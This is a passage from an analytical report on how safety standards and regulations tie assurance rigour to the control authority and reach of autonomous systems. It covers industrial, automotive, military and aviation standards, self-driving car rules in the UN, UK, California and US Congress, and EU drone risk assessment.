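This works less well when the system's decision changes what happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a monitor that watches a self-driving car's plans and either allows each one or intervenes. If it allows a plan, what happens next usually shows whether that was right. If it makes the car brake and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the simulation may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad leave this uncertainty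 out of their calculations.

They also show that records need to distinguish between a monitor braking unnecessarily and failing to brake when it should. If the log lists four failures without their kind, the assessors may be too optimistic about the monitor, even if they try to interpret the log cautiously.

The other drawback of relying on outcomes is delay, because a missed cancer may take a year or more to appear, and by then the hospital may be using a newer version of the AI. Outcome data also comes only from real use, so it can't be required before the first patient or the first ride, though it can be required before the next thousand.

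Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of a car's deployment depends on the evidence from earlier stages. Littlewood and Strigini's result gives a rough idea of how fast such a deployment could grow. For someone with no prior opinion, a system that has completed *t* uses without a serious failure has a 90% chance of completing another *t*/9 without one. A regulator who wanted that much assurance at every stage could let total use grow by about 11% each time, so a hundredfold increase would take 44 stages. Good prior evidence would justify larger steps, while a major update might require smaller ones.

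## How engineering standards tie rigour to control authority

Because testing alone can't prove very low failure rates, engineers in dangerous industries also control how carefully a system is built and checked. Their standards assign each system an assurance level, and higher levels require more analysis, testing and independent review. The level depends on how bad a failure would be and on what could still prevent harm afterwards, not on how capable the system is. A neural network and a simple timer would get the same level if they could cause the same accident and people had the same chance of stopping it.

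### Risk reduction in industrial plants

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant or stop a train. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without the safety system, decide how often they could tolerate it, and divide one by the other. Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, calls the gap between the two the necessary risk reduction. It determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. These are the bands for a system that has to act only occasionally:

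| Level | Risk reduction factor | Tolerable failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the owner can tolerate a rupture once every 20,000 years. The risk then has to be reduced by a factor of 20,000/10, or 2,000. An operator who opens a valve by hand when an alarm sounds, and succeeds nine times in ten, supplies a factor of 10. The automatic shutdown system has to supply the remaining factor of 200, which puts it in SIL 2. If the owner removes the operator, the shutdown system has to supply the full 2,000 and moves up to SIL 3, even though its software hasn't changed.

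The operator gets this credit only if they are independent of the shutdown system. Rausand's test requires that no common-cause failure could disable both. An alarm that reads the same pressure sensor as the shutdown system would fail that test.

The same arithmetic can also lower a requirement. If a better controller let the pressure reach a dangerous level only once every 100 years, the necessary risk reduction would be a factor of 200, and SIL 2 would be enough even without the operator. But the owner would be relying on the controller for a tenfold reduction in risk, and would need evidence that it delivers one.

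Engineers can't calculate the tolerable frequency, because it is a social and political choice. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) mentions a judgment that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. A hundredfold difference corresponds to two safety integrity levels.

### Whether a driver can step in

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* describes IEC 61508's levels as one-dimensional because each is just a range of failure probabilities, while ISO 26262 combines three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (probably fatal). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely a car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

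Engineers look up the three ratings in a table to find the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. As long as no rating is 0, the table is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane. One hazard is that the system unexpectedly stops working at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway. The car could leave the road and hit something solid, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time on such roads, so the exposure is E4. NHTSA's appendices to the study give a controllability of C1 for an attentive driver, because the driver can steer. The three numbers add up to 8, which means ASIL B.

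The rating rises if the driver is looking at a phone. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) assumes C3 whenever the driver isn't engaged. That brings the total to 10, which makes the same fault ASIL D, the highest level.

Four of the five hazards in the study rise from B to D in this way. The exception is steering too hard, which is D even with an attentive driver, presumably because the car can leave its lane before anyone could correct it. This is control authority in the strict sense. Lower speed reduces the danger, so below 40 km/h on a divided highway with no pedestrians, the same fault needs only ordinary quality management. But a hazard takes the level of its worst situation, so a carmaker could use the lower level only if the system never operated anywhere more dangerous.

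The higher level affects the design as well as the paperwork. If the driver is attentive, a lane-centring system can switch itself off when it detects a fault, for example when its two controllers disagree. If the driver may not be attentive, the system has to keep steering after the fault, perhaps by using three controllers and following the majority. The steering mechanism needs a backup too, because extra controllers don't help if a single fault can disable the steering.

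A system's capability can affect its ASIL indirectly, through its effect on the driver. Brewer and colleagues found no definitive evidence that lane centring made drivers complacent, but the systems were then too unreliable for drivers to trust. In a magazine's test, the systems in several luxury cars disengaged at least once per mile on average. Brewer and colleagues expected driver attention to become a problem once the systems rarely needed help. A better system could therefore receive a higher ASIL than a worse one, in line with the thesis, but only if somebody revises the controllability rating.

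That rating is a matter of judgment. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers need about 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 120 km/h, a car travels 23 metres in 0.7 seconds and 333 metres in 10 seconds. Brewer and colleagues suggest presuming that drivers are disengaged unless a reliable mechanism checks. That mechanism would need its own safety assessment because it could be wrong. Ford's driver monitor, for example, rated an inattentive driver as attentive before the San Antonio crash.

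The ASIL also does not depend on how many cars are sold, so a fault gets the same level in a model that sells 1,000 cars as in one that sells 10 million.

### Degrees of control in military software

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E explicitly grades software by how much control it has, as well as by how severe the harm could be. The standard uses these criteria because engineers can't estimate the reliability of software as they do that of hardware, according to a passage from it quoted by the software-testing company LDRA. Analysts often assume that the software will fail, according to a presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association.

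Engineers put each software function in one of five control categories and combine this with the severity of the possible accident to get a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding. An accident is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone and "critical" if it could cause lasting injury.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody has an assured chance to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
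| Semi-autonomous: a person or independent system has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software informs an operator's decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no safety-specific work. According to another presentation from NDIA, if engineers skip the required work, the hazard gets a risk level based on its index, which for index 1 is "high".

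Suppose a supply truck could kill someone in a crash. Under MIL-STD-882E, software that suggests routes to the truck's human driver has an index of 3. Software that drives the truck has an index of 1, the strictest, whether or not a supervisor has time to stop it. Relaxing this to index 2 requires independent backups and someone or something else to complete each command. For less severe accidents, having a supervisor is enough to relax the index from 1 to 2. An attentive driver, by contrast, can lower an ASIL by two levels. The military approach seems safer, given how often supervisors miss rare errors.

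AcqNotes, a guide to US defence procurement, notes that hazards from AI and autonomy go through the same process as other hazards. NASA has a different scheme for its own software, and one criterion is how far humans depend on the system. That dependence can grow without changing the control category.

### Failure severity in airliner software

DO-178C, the main standard for software in airliners, sets its levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and has no control categories. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E.

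Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but the difference in work is larger than that count suggests. Someone independent of the developer has to confirm 30 of the objectives at Level A and only 5 at Level C. Tests at Level C have to run every statement in the program, and tests at Level A also have to show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

Human control still matters because it affects how severe a failure is. Pilots usually have time to take over if an autopilot disconnects at cruising altitude, but they may not if it pushes the nose down just before landing. The worst case determines the function's assurance level, so software that can act when pilots have no time to respond tends to get a high one.

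DO-178C doesn't attach a failure rate to any of its levels. Level A describes how carefully people developed and checked the software, and it is a separate claim that this care makes dangerous faults rare.

### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but the farther it is from an airport, the longer the remaining engine has to keep running. Regulators once kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, as Defense Daily recounts. They now allow longer distances under rules known as ETOPS, if the engines are reliable enough.

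The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, the US version, sets a maximum rate of in-flight engine shutdowns for each diversion time (the time needed to reach an airport). The rate is a 12-month average across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. The last column below, calculated from the rule's figures, gives the chance that the second engine also fails during the longest diversion. The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently and uses 330 minutes as an example of a time beyond 180.

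| Diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing the second engine |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 18,000 |

The diversion time nearly triples from the top row to the bottom, but the chance of losing the second engine falls because the permitted shutdown rate is five times lower. For the 120-minute approval, a manufacturer whose rate is above 0.02 must also list fixes that would bring it down to 0.02. The United Arab Emirates' regulator, the GCAA, describes a continuous curve of diversion time against engine reliability, which it divides into steps for practical reasons.

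This is probably the clearest precedent for the thesis. The stricter rate applies when a manufacturer wants permission for its aircraft to fly farther from an airport, not just because its engines are better. An aircraft with a rate of 0.04 can keep flying routes within 120 minutes of an airport. After approval, manufacturers must still give airlines the service information needed to keep the worldwide rate within the limit, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

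The rule also normally requires manufacturers to correct the cause of every engine shutdown, but the FAA doesn't require this if the worldwide shutdown rate is at or below 0.02, or 0.01 for approvals beyond 180 minutes. A good record therefore reduces the work required within a role, but the record has to be better for a larger role.

ETOPS works partly because engine shutdowns are common enough to count. The usual route to approval requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service. If all those hours fell within the 12 months, the strictest rate would allow two shutdowns. An aircraft whose true rate was twice the limit would average five shutdowns and have only about a 12% chance of two or fewer. Manufacturers can also qualify with 15,000 hours of service, or none, if they do much more design analysis and testing.

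The assumption that the two engines fail independently is the weak point. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on both engines could stop both, and a low rate of single-engine shutdowns is little evidence that this won't happen.

### Whether more rigour prevents failures

Regulators can check an engine's shutdown rate, but they usually can't check whether Level A software fails less often than Level C software would in the same role. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that its systems met their safety requirements. That is an impressive record for methods they describe as quite elementary, mainly code reviews, testing and automated code analysis.

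The safety record of airliners is weak evidence for the assurance levels themselves, because there is no comparison group of airliners with flight controls built only to Level C. Airliners also have backup systems and trained pilots, which prevent accidents regardless of the software's quality. The record is therefore consistent with Level A being necessary, but also with Level C being enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures that did happen to requirements that overlooked or underestimated a hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. Closer inspection of the code would probably not have helped, since the software did what its requirements specified. Those requirements were too lenient because Boeing had rated the hazard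 as less than catastrophic, wrongly assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

The tank calculation has the same weakness. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) warns that looking only at probabilities can hide uncertainty in the assumptions behind them. If the operator in the tank example succeeded only half the time instead of nine times in ten, ruptures would happen five times as often as the owner meant to allow, even though the shutdown system would still meet every requirement of SIL 2.

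### Machine learning

Traditional verification compares a system with a specification of how it should work. A machine-learning system has no such specification for what it has learned, and its developers can't explain in detail how it reaches its results. Bloomfield and Rushby say assessors must therefore rely on methods such as random testing and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, which provide very little confidence.

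Some of the required work also means little when applied to a neural network. A conventional program runs different code for different inputs, so tests that cover every statement exercise much of its behaviour, but a neural network runs nearly the same code whatever the input. If an AI reads X-rays, testing it on one film might cover every statement in the program and still reveal almost nothing about how it reads other films.

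All the standards above start from a known use, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what its customers will do with it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend working through representative applications in detail. They also want developers to consider minor risks as well as worst cases, because a minor risk can become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale.

The main proposed solution is to put a simpler component, called a guard, around the AI. Engineers don't need to understand everything that happens in a reactor core to shut the reactor down when its temperature or pressure leaves a safe range. Similarly, a guard could stop a robot arm whenever a person comes too close, however the AI had decided to move it. The guard would then need the high assurance level, and the AI could have a lower one.

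A guard works best when checking a result is easier than producing it. This is often true of a robot arm, but no simple device can detect when an AI has misread an X-ray. A second AI could read the same X-ray, but the two may fail together, as separately written programs can. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect such a backup to improve safety more than confidence in that safety.

### Everyday and critical confidence

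Bloomfield and Rushby's broadest criticism is that extra effort can't raise methods for everyday systems to critical levels, which require "different methods of development and justification". They argue that as the stakes rise, both the safety target and assessors' confidence have to rise.

An invented example shows why. Suppose testing has ruled out failure rates above 1 in 100,000 hours. If that is also the target, the test is enough. But if the target is 1 in a billion hours, the assessors need other evidence to cover the gap. Suppose they are 95% confident in that evidence, and that the rate could be as high as 1 in 100,000 if they are wrong. The expected failure rate is then about

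0.05 × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That expected rate is 500 times the target, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the assessors are wrong. They would need 99.99% confidence to bring it down to about twice the target. Confidence of 95% is high for many everyday products, but here it would defeat the purpose of the target.

The confidence assessors need also depends on the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking how much harm a wrong approval could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. If a city wrongly approves ten robotaxis, it can discover the mistake and withdraw them before they do much harm. The same software in every car a manufacturer sells could do far more harm before the first investigation finished, so approving that wider use should require more confidence.

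## Automated driving rules and who must watch the road

Most rules for automated driving depend on whether a person or the car has to watch the road. They usually take their categories from SAE International, an engineers' association, whose document J3016 defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong |
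|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | The driver and the system share the work | The driver | The driver |
| 2 | The system | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The system | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system |
| 5 | The system | The system | The system |

Systems up to Level 4 usually work only in certain conditions, such as on motorways or in good weather. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere a person can.

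The levels divide responsibility and don't rank cars by skill or safety. A shuttle that drives slowly around a business park with nobody on board is Level 4. A car that can cross a whole city, stopping at red lights and turning at junctions, is Level 2 if its maker requires a driver to supervise it. A level also doesn't indicate how often a system fails. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) notes that J3016 is explicitly not a safety standard, and criticises the industry for promoting it as a basis for safety rules.

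The levels are closer to a measure of control authority. A Level 2 driver who is paying attention may be able to prevent a crash, while a Level 3 driver may be reading when the car makes a mistake. Stricter requirements for Level 3 systems therefore follow the same logic as the engineering standards, which require more rigour when nobody can step in. But a level only specifies who is supposed to be watching the road, and in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes the drivers weren't watching.

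### What the UN rules ask of carmakers

A forum hosted by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle regulations for much of the world. Its Regulation 171, from 2024, covers Level 2 driver assistance. The driver stays responsible, so much of what a carmaker has to show concerns the driver. The system must check that the driver is paying attention and give escalating warnings if not, and the carmaker must not suggest that the car can drive itself.

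Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. The car drives itself on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and since 2023 up to 130 km/h. The driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals, and normally gets at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop. The maker therefore has to show that the car can drive safely during those seconds. Both regulations also require an audit of the maker's safety processes and monitoring of the cars after sale.

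In June 2026, the forum adopted rules for systems that do all the driving, including in cars without a steering wheel. The rules are split into a UN regulation and a companion "global technical regulation" because countries check cars differently. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of car before it goes on sale, while American carmakers certify their own. The US delegation voted for the rules, but they have no legal force in the US until NHTSA writes its own version, according to the law firm Covington's review, *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

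The new rules set four main requirements for the maker. It must have a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding hazards, controlling changes and responding to incidents. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that auditors must check this system and that it must cover the product's whole life. The maker must also test the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that the simulations are credible. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) explains that it must present a safety case for the car's ability to do all the driving. After selling the cars, the maker must keep monitoring how they perform and report the results.

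These parts matter more in the new rules than fixed tests with a pass mark, according to the meeting notes in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is sensible for a car that must drive around a whole city, because no list of test manoeuvres could cover everything it will meet, and a maker could tune its software to a published list. But much now depends on the people who read the safety case, and an authority with few specialists may approve a weak argument that a fixed test would have exposed.

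### The competent and careful driver

The 2026 rules still use a human benchmark, requiring the system to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard is higher than the average driver but harder to measure, because nobody has reliable crash rates for sober, attentive drivers.

Regulation 157 partly avoids this problem by describing such a driver in numbers. In one of its models, when another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 42 metres in that time. If this driver could have avoided the collision, the system has to avoid it too.

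This approach works for a car cutting in on a motorway, but a driverless taxi encounters far more kinds of situation. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance under which makers themselves would explain how they apply the human reference. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) says makers could compare the system with a model driver or describe how a careful driver behaves, and should allow for national differences. Two makers could therefore set different standards for the same junction, and an approval authority would have to judge whether each was high enough.

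The rules require several things beyond matching a careful human driver. The maker has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which can include failures that human drivers don't have, such as the mass stalling of robotaxis in San Francisco's power cut. Comparing one car with one careful driver wouldn't reveal that danger, but a hazard analysis of the whole service might, and monitoring after sale certainly should.

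So parity is a minimum for how safely the car drives, and the audits and monitoring continue however far the car exceeds it. This conflicts with the view that scrutiny should end at parity, but it supports only part of the thesis, because the human standard doesn't become stricter as a fleet grows. A maker with 100,000 cars has to match the same careful driver as a maker with 100. An authority might decide that a risk it would tolerate in a small fleet is unreasonable in a large one, but it would have to make that argument itself.

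The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes a little further. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make Britain's roads safer with these vehicles than without them. Because the second aim concerns total harm, it could count against a service whose cars drive carefully but add a lot of traffic.

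The Act also makes a company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car alerts them to. If nobody on board has that duty, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act, a vehicle drives autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A supervised system therefore falls outside the authorisation scheme, however capable it is. The Act partly addresses this gap by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think the car drives itself.

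### California's stages

Under rules the California DMV adopted in April, a company must test its vehicles with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which California had previously barred from automated driving.

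The company must also submit a safety case. According to a client briefing by Covington (2026), the safety case must cover 14 areas the DMV selected, and the DMV will examine the argument itself, with outside experts if necessary. This differs from federal practice, under which companies can volunteer a safety self-assessment that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on.

The tenfold difference in mileage most plausibly reflects the harm a crash can do. A fully loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about 20 times as much as an ordinary car, so it carries about 20 times as much energy at the same speed. If an average truck crash did ten times as much harm, a failure-free test would have to be ten times as long. Capability can't explain the difference, because a car and a truck running equally good software would still face different requirements.

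The DMV didn't give this or any other reason in its announcement, and the rule fits this reason only roughly. A delivery truck just over the weight limit needs ten times the mileage of a large pickup just under it, though their crashes would be about equally bad. Some miles also provide less evidence of safety than others, since a truck that stays on freeways can cover 500,000 miles while encountering few pedestrians or junctions.

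Neither mileage is enough to establish much about serious crashes. The table shows the event rates that a testing stage could rule out with 95% confidence if the event never happened during it, using RAND's figures for US drivers. For example, 50,000 miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than 5,500 times the human rate.

| Event that never happens during the stage | Rates ruled out by 50,000 miles | Rates ruled out by 500,000 miles |
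|---|---|---|
| Death | Above 5,500 times the human rate | Above 550 times |
| Reported injury | Above 78 times | Above 8 times |
| Reported crash | Above 32 times | Above 3 times |

A light vehicle with ten times the human crash rate would still have about a 39% chance of finishing a stage without a reported crash. The human rates are averages for all vehicles, so the comparison is rougher for trucks.

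The miles are more useful for finding common faults. A fault that appears on average once every 10,000 miles has a better than 99% chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles. In the first stage, a trained safety driver is there to deal with it. The miles also give the company practice at running a service.

Any claim about deaths and serious injuries therefore has to rest on the safety case. The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before approving deployment, but Covington notes that the regulations don't define the phrase. This lets the DMV ask for stronger evidence from a company with bigger plans, but companies can't easily predict what will be enough.

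The required mileage doesn't depend on how many vehicles the company intends to run. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 51 million miles between March and June 2026. At that rate, it covers the 100,000 miles required for both light-vehicle stages combined in less than five hours. For a service of that size, the DMV's powers after deployment matter more than the testing mileage.

Here the rules do change with a system's role. A company needs a modified permit for any of seven kinds of change, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation. Modifying the permit means meeting further mileage and safety-case requirements. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which it drives. Waymo's freeway ban in November was a limit on location.

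The rules also address some of the harm that crash statistics miss. Companies must report vehicles that become stuck. When emergency officials close off an area, a company has two minutes to direct its vehicles out. This should help firefighters, but a fleet that has stalled because its remote workers are overwhelmed may not be able to move.

### The Level 2 gap

Many US states, including California, apply their automated driving rules only from Level 3 upward. A company can avoid these rules by declaring that a human supervises its system. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 Loophole" in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. He argues that a Level 4 test car with a safety driver looks much the same from outside as a Level 2 car with a supervising owner. In both, a person watches the automation and is supposed to intervene, and he says the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer".

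Suppose one company tests 100 cars with trained safety drivers. It needs a permit and has to report problems. Another company sells the same software to 100,000 customers as a Level 2 system. If each customer uses it for 10,000 miles a year, the software drives a billion miles a year with ordinary drivers as the backup. The second company needs no permit, even though its software is used far more widely and is probably supervised less well.

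The gap also becomes more dangerous as systems improve. In Koopman's example, a driver whose car stops itself at only half of stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but hardly anyone will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the next. Both cars are Level 2 and face the same rules.

Companies could use remote supervision to classify even robotaxis as Level 2. Koopman imagines one person watching ten of them from an office while the company maintains that a human is supervising. He would apply autonomous vehicle regulations to any vehicle whose motion someone can control remotely, and to advanced Level 2 systems that are easy to confuse with Level 4.

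Carmakers reply that these systems need a driver. Tesla told California's DMV in 2020 that its city-driving software was Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it constantly, and listed things the software might not handle, including roadworks and emergency vehicles. The industry also points out that Level 2 cars are already regulated. NHTSA collects reports of their crashes and can press for recalls, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers. Carmakers worry that requiring permits for every driver-assistance feature would delay products that may prevent crashes.

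The reply is persuasive for simple systems. A lane-centring feature that disengages once a mile keeps its driver alert, and requiring robotaxi permits for it would achieve little. But the reply gets weaker as systems can handle more situations, because drivers then have less reason to watch the road. Recalls are no substitute for evidence before sale, since they usually follow crashes.

*Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* proposes separating finished products that work like cruise control from test platforms in customers' hands, and holding the test platforms to SAE J3018, a guide to testing automated vehicles safely on public roads. Another option is to let a maker keep the Level 2 label only if it can show how often ordinary customers catch the system's mistakes. Regulation 171 partly addresses this by requiring the car to monitor its driver, but monitoring attention doesn't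 measure how many errors drivers catch.

The US has no equivalent of Regulation 171. The NTSB asked NHTSA in March 2026 to regulate Level 2 systems, and Covington reported in June that NHTSA had not yet responded.

### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would leave the gap open because it would require a safety case for systems at Levels 3 to 5 but not at Level 2. Makers would need a safety case for each version of a system, which is sensible because updates can make old evidence less relevant.

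No regulator would have to approve the safety case before the cars went on sale. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that makers would certify their own vehicles and show NHTSA the safety case on request. It adds that the required abilities are defined with words such as "sufficient" and "appropriately", which a maker and a regulator could easily interpret differently.

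The bill would stop states from banning the sale of vehicles with such a safety case. Sidley thinks states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence, so it is unclear how much of California's scheme would survive. A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February with support from industry and opposition from unions, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. The full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on it by June.

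For Level 2, Congress has focused on what carmakers tell buyers. The Know Before You Drive Act would bar them from giving the impression that driver assistance can drive the car by itself, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). Honest advertising might correct what drivers believe when they buy the car, but it would do less to correct what they learn from 999 successful stops.

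The BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill, would require makers to demonstrate that an automated truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite that title, only a House committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2. The bill would also require a human operator on board any automated vehicle carrying hazardous materials or mainly children, no matter how well it drives.

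None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The House postponed its vote on the transport bill until after the summer (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*), and Congress then extended the existing programmes to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). After the November elections, Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, expected work on a long-term bill to continue in 2027. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in January lapse, so their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

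NHTSA can act without a new law, but so far it has mostly proposed removing requirements that make no sense for driverless cars. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also working on rules for how these cars behave on the road.

### The cap on exempt vehicles

US safety standards assume that a car has a driver, so they require equipment such as a brake pedal. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year from some of these standards if the vehicles would be at least as safe as ones that comply. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, received the first exemption for commercial use of a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The exemption lasts two years, so it covers at most 5,000 vehicles.

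The proposal to raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year appeared in a separate bill, H.R. 7389, and was never part of the SELF DRIVE Act. The February text, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would also have let exemptions last five years, so that one exemption could cover 450,000 vehicles. If NHTSA took more than a year to decide on a complete application, the application would have counted as approved.

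The increase seems to have been dropped in May. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), the replacement text for the full committee, lists no section on exemptions. Fleet Maintenance's *House committee advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which includes R2R provisions* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by 48 votes to 1. Peters and colleagues found no major provisions on autonomous vehicles in the approved bill.

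A cap on vehicles directly limits reach, but this one wrongly depends on whether a vehicle has manual controls. It applies to Zoox, whose vehicles have none. Waymo runs more than 4,000 driverless cars without needing an exemption because its cars still have steering wheels and pedals. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. If it removes enough requirements of this kind, vehicles like Zoox's will escape the cap without any change in the law or new evidence about how well they drive.

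The size of the cap still matters while it applies. Waymo's cars each drive roughly 50,000 miles a year. At that rate, 2,500 vehicles would cover 125 million miles in their first year, and 90,000 would cover 4.5 billion. Human drivers would cause about 1.4 deaths over the shorter distance and 49 over the longer one. If the vehicles were twice as dangerous as human drivers, the smaller fleet would cause one or two extra deaths that year and the larger fleet about 49. If they were 80% safer, the smaller fleet would prevent about one death and the larger fleet about 39.

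Both errors are harmful, which is a reason to raise the cap as evidence accumulates. A company that put 2,500 vehicles on the road at the start of each year would have about 375 million miles of driving after two years, more than the 275 million miles without a death needed to show parity under RAND's method. A regulator could then raise the cap for companies whose vehicles had done well. The February bill would instead have raised it to 90,000 for every company at once.

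## Drone and aircraft rules based on exposure and authority

The European Union regulates drone flights according to the danger they pose to bystanders. Flights in the "open" category need no permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay below 120 metres, remain within its pilot's sight and keep away from crowds. Flights that break any of these limits usually fall into the "specific" category, where the operator needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those that carry passengers, and works much like the rules for crewed aircraft. The same drone can therefore move from the open category to the specific category if its operator flies it out of sight.

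The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, wants the same level of safety in all three categories. But operators can't automatically use the record of the many drones in the open category as evidence for flights in the specific category, because those flights take place in more dangerous surroundings.

### Grading a flight

An operator in the specific category carries out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) unless a ready-made scenario covers the flight. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, published the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The EU adopted it in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

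The operator describes the flight, scores the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft, and combines the scores into a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The SAIL determines which safety objectives the operator has to meet and how strong the evidence must be. The operator collects the evidence in a portfolio, a kind of safety case.

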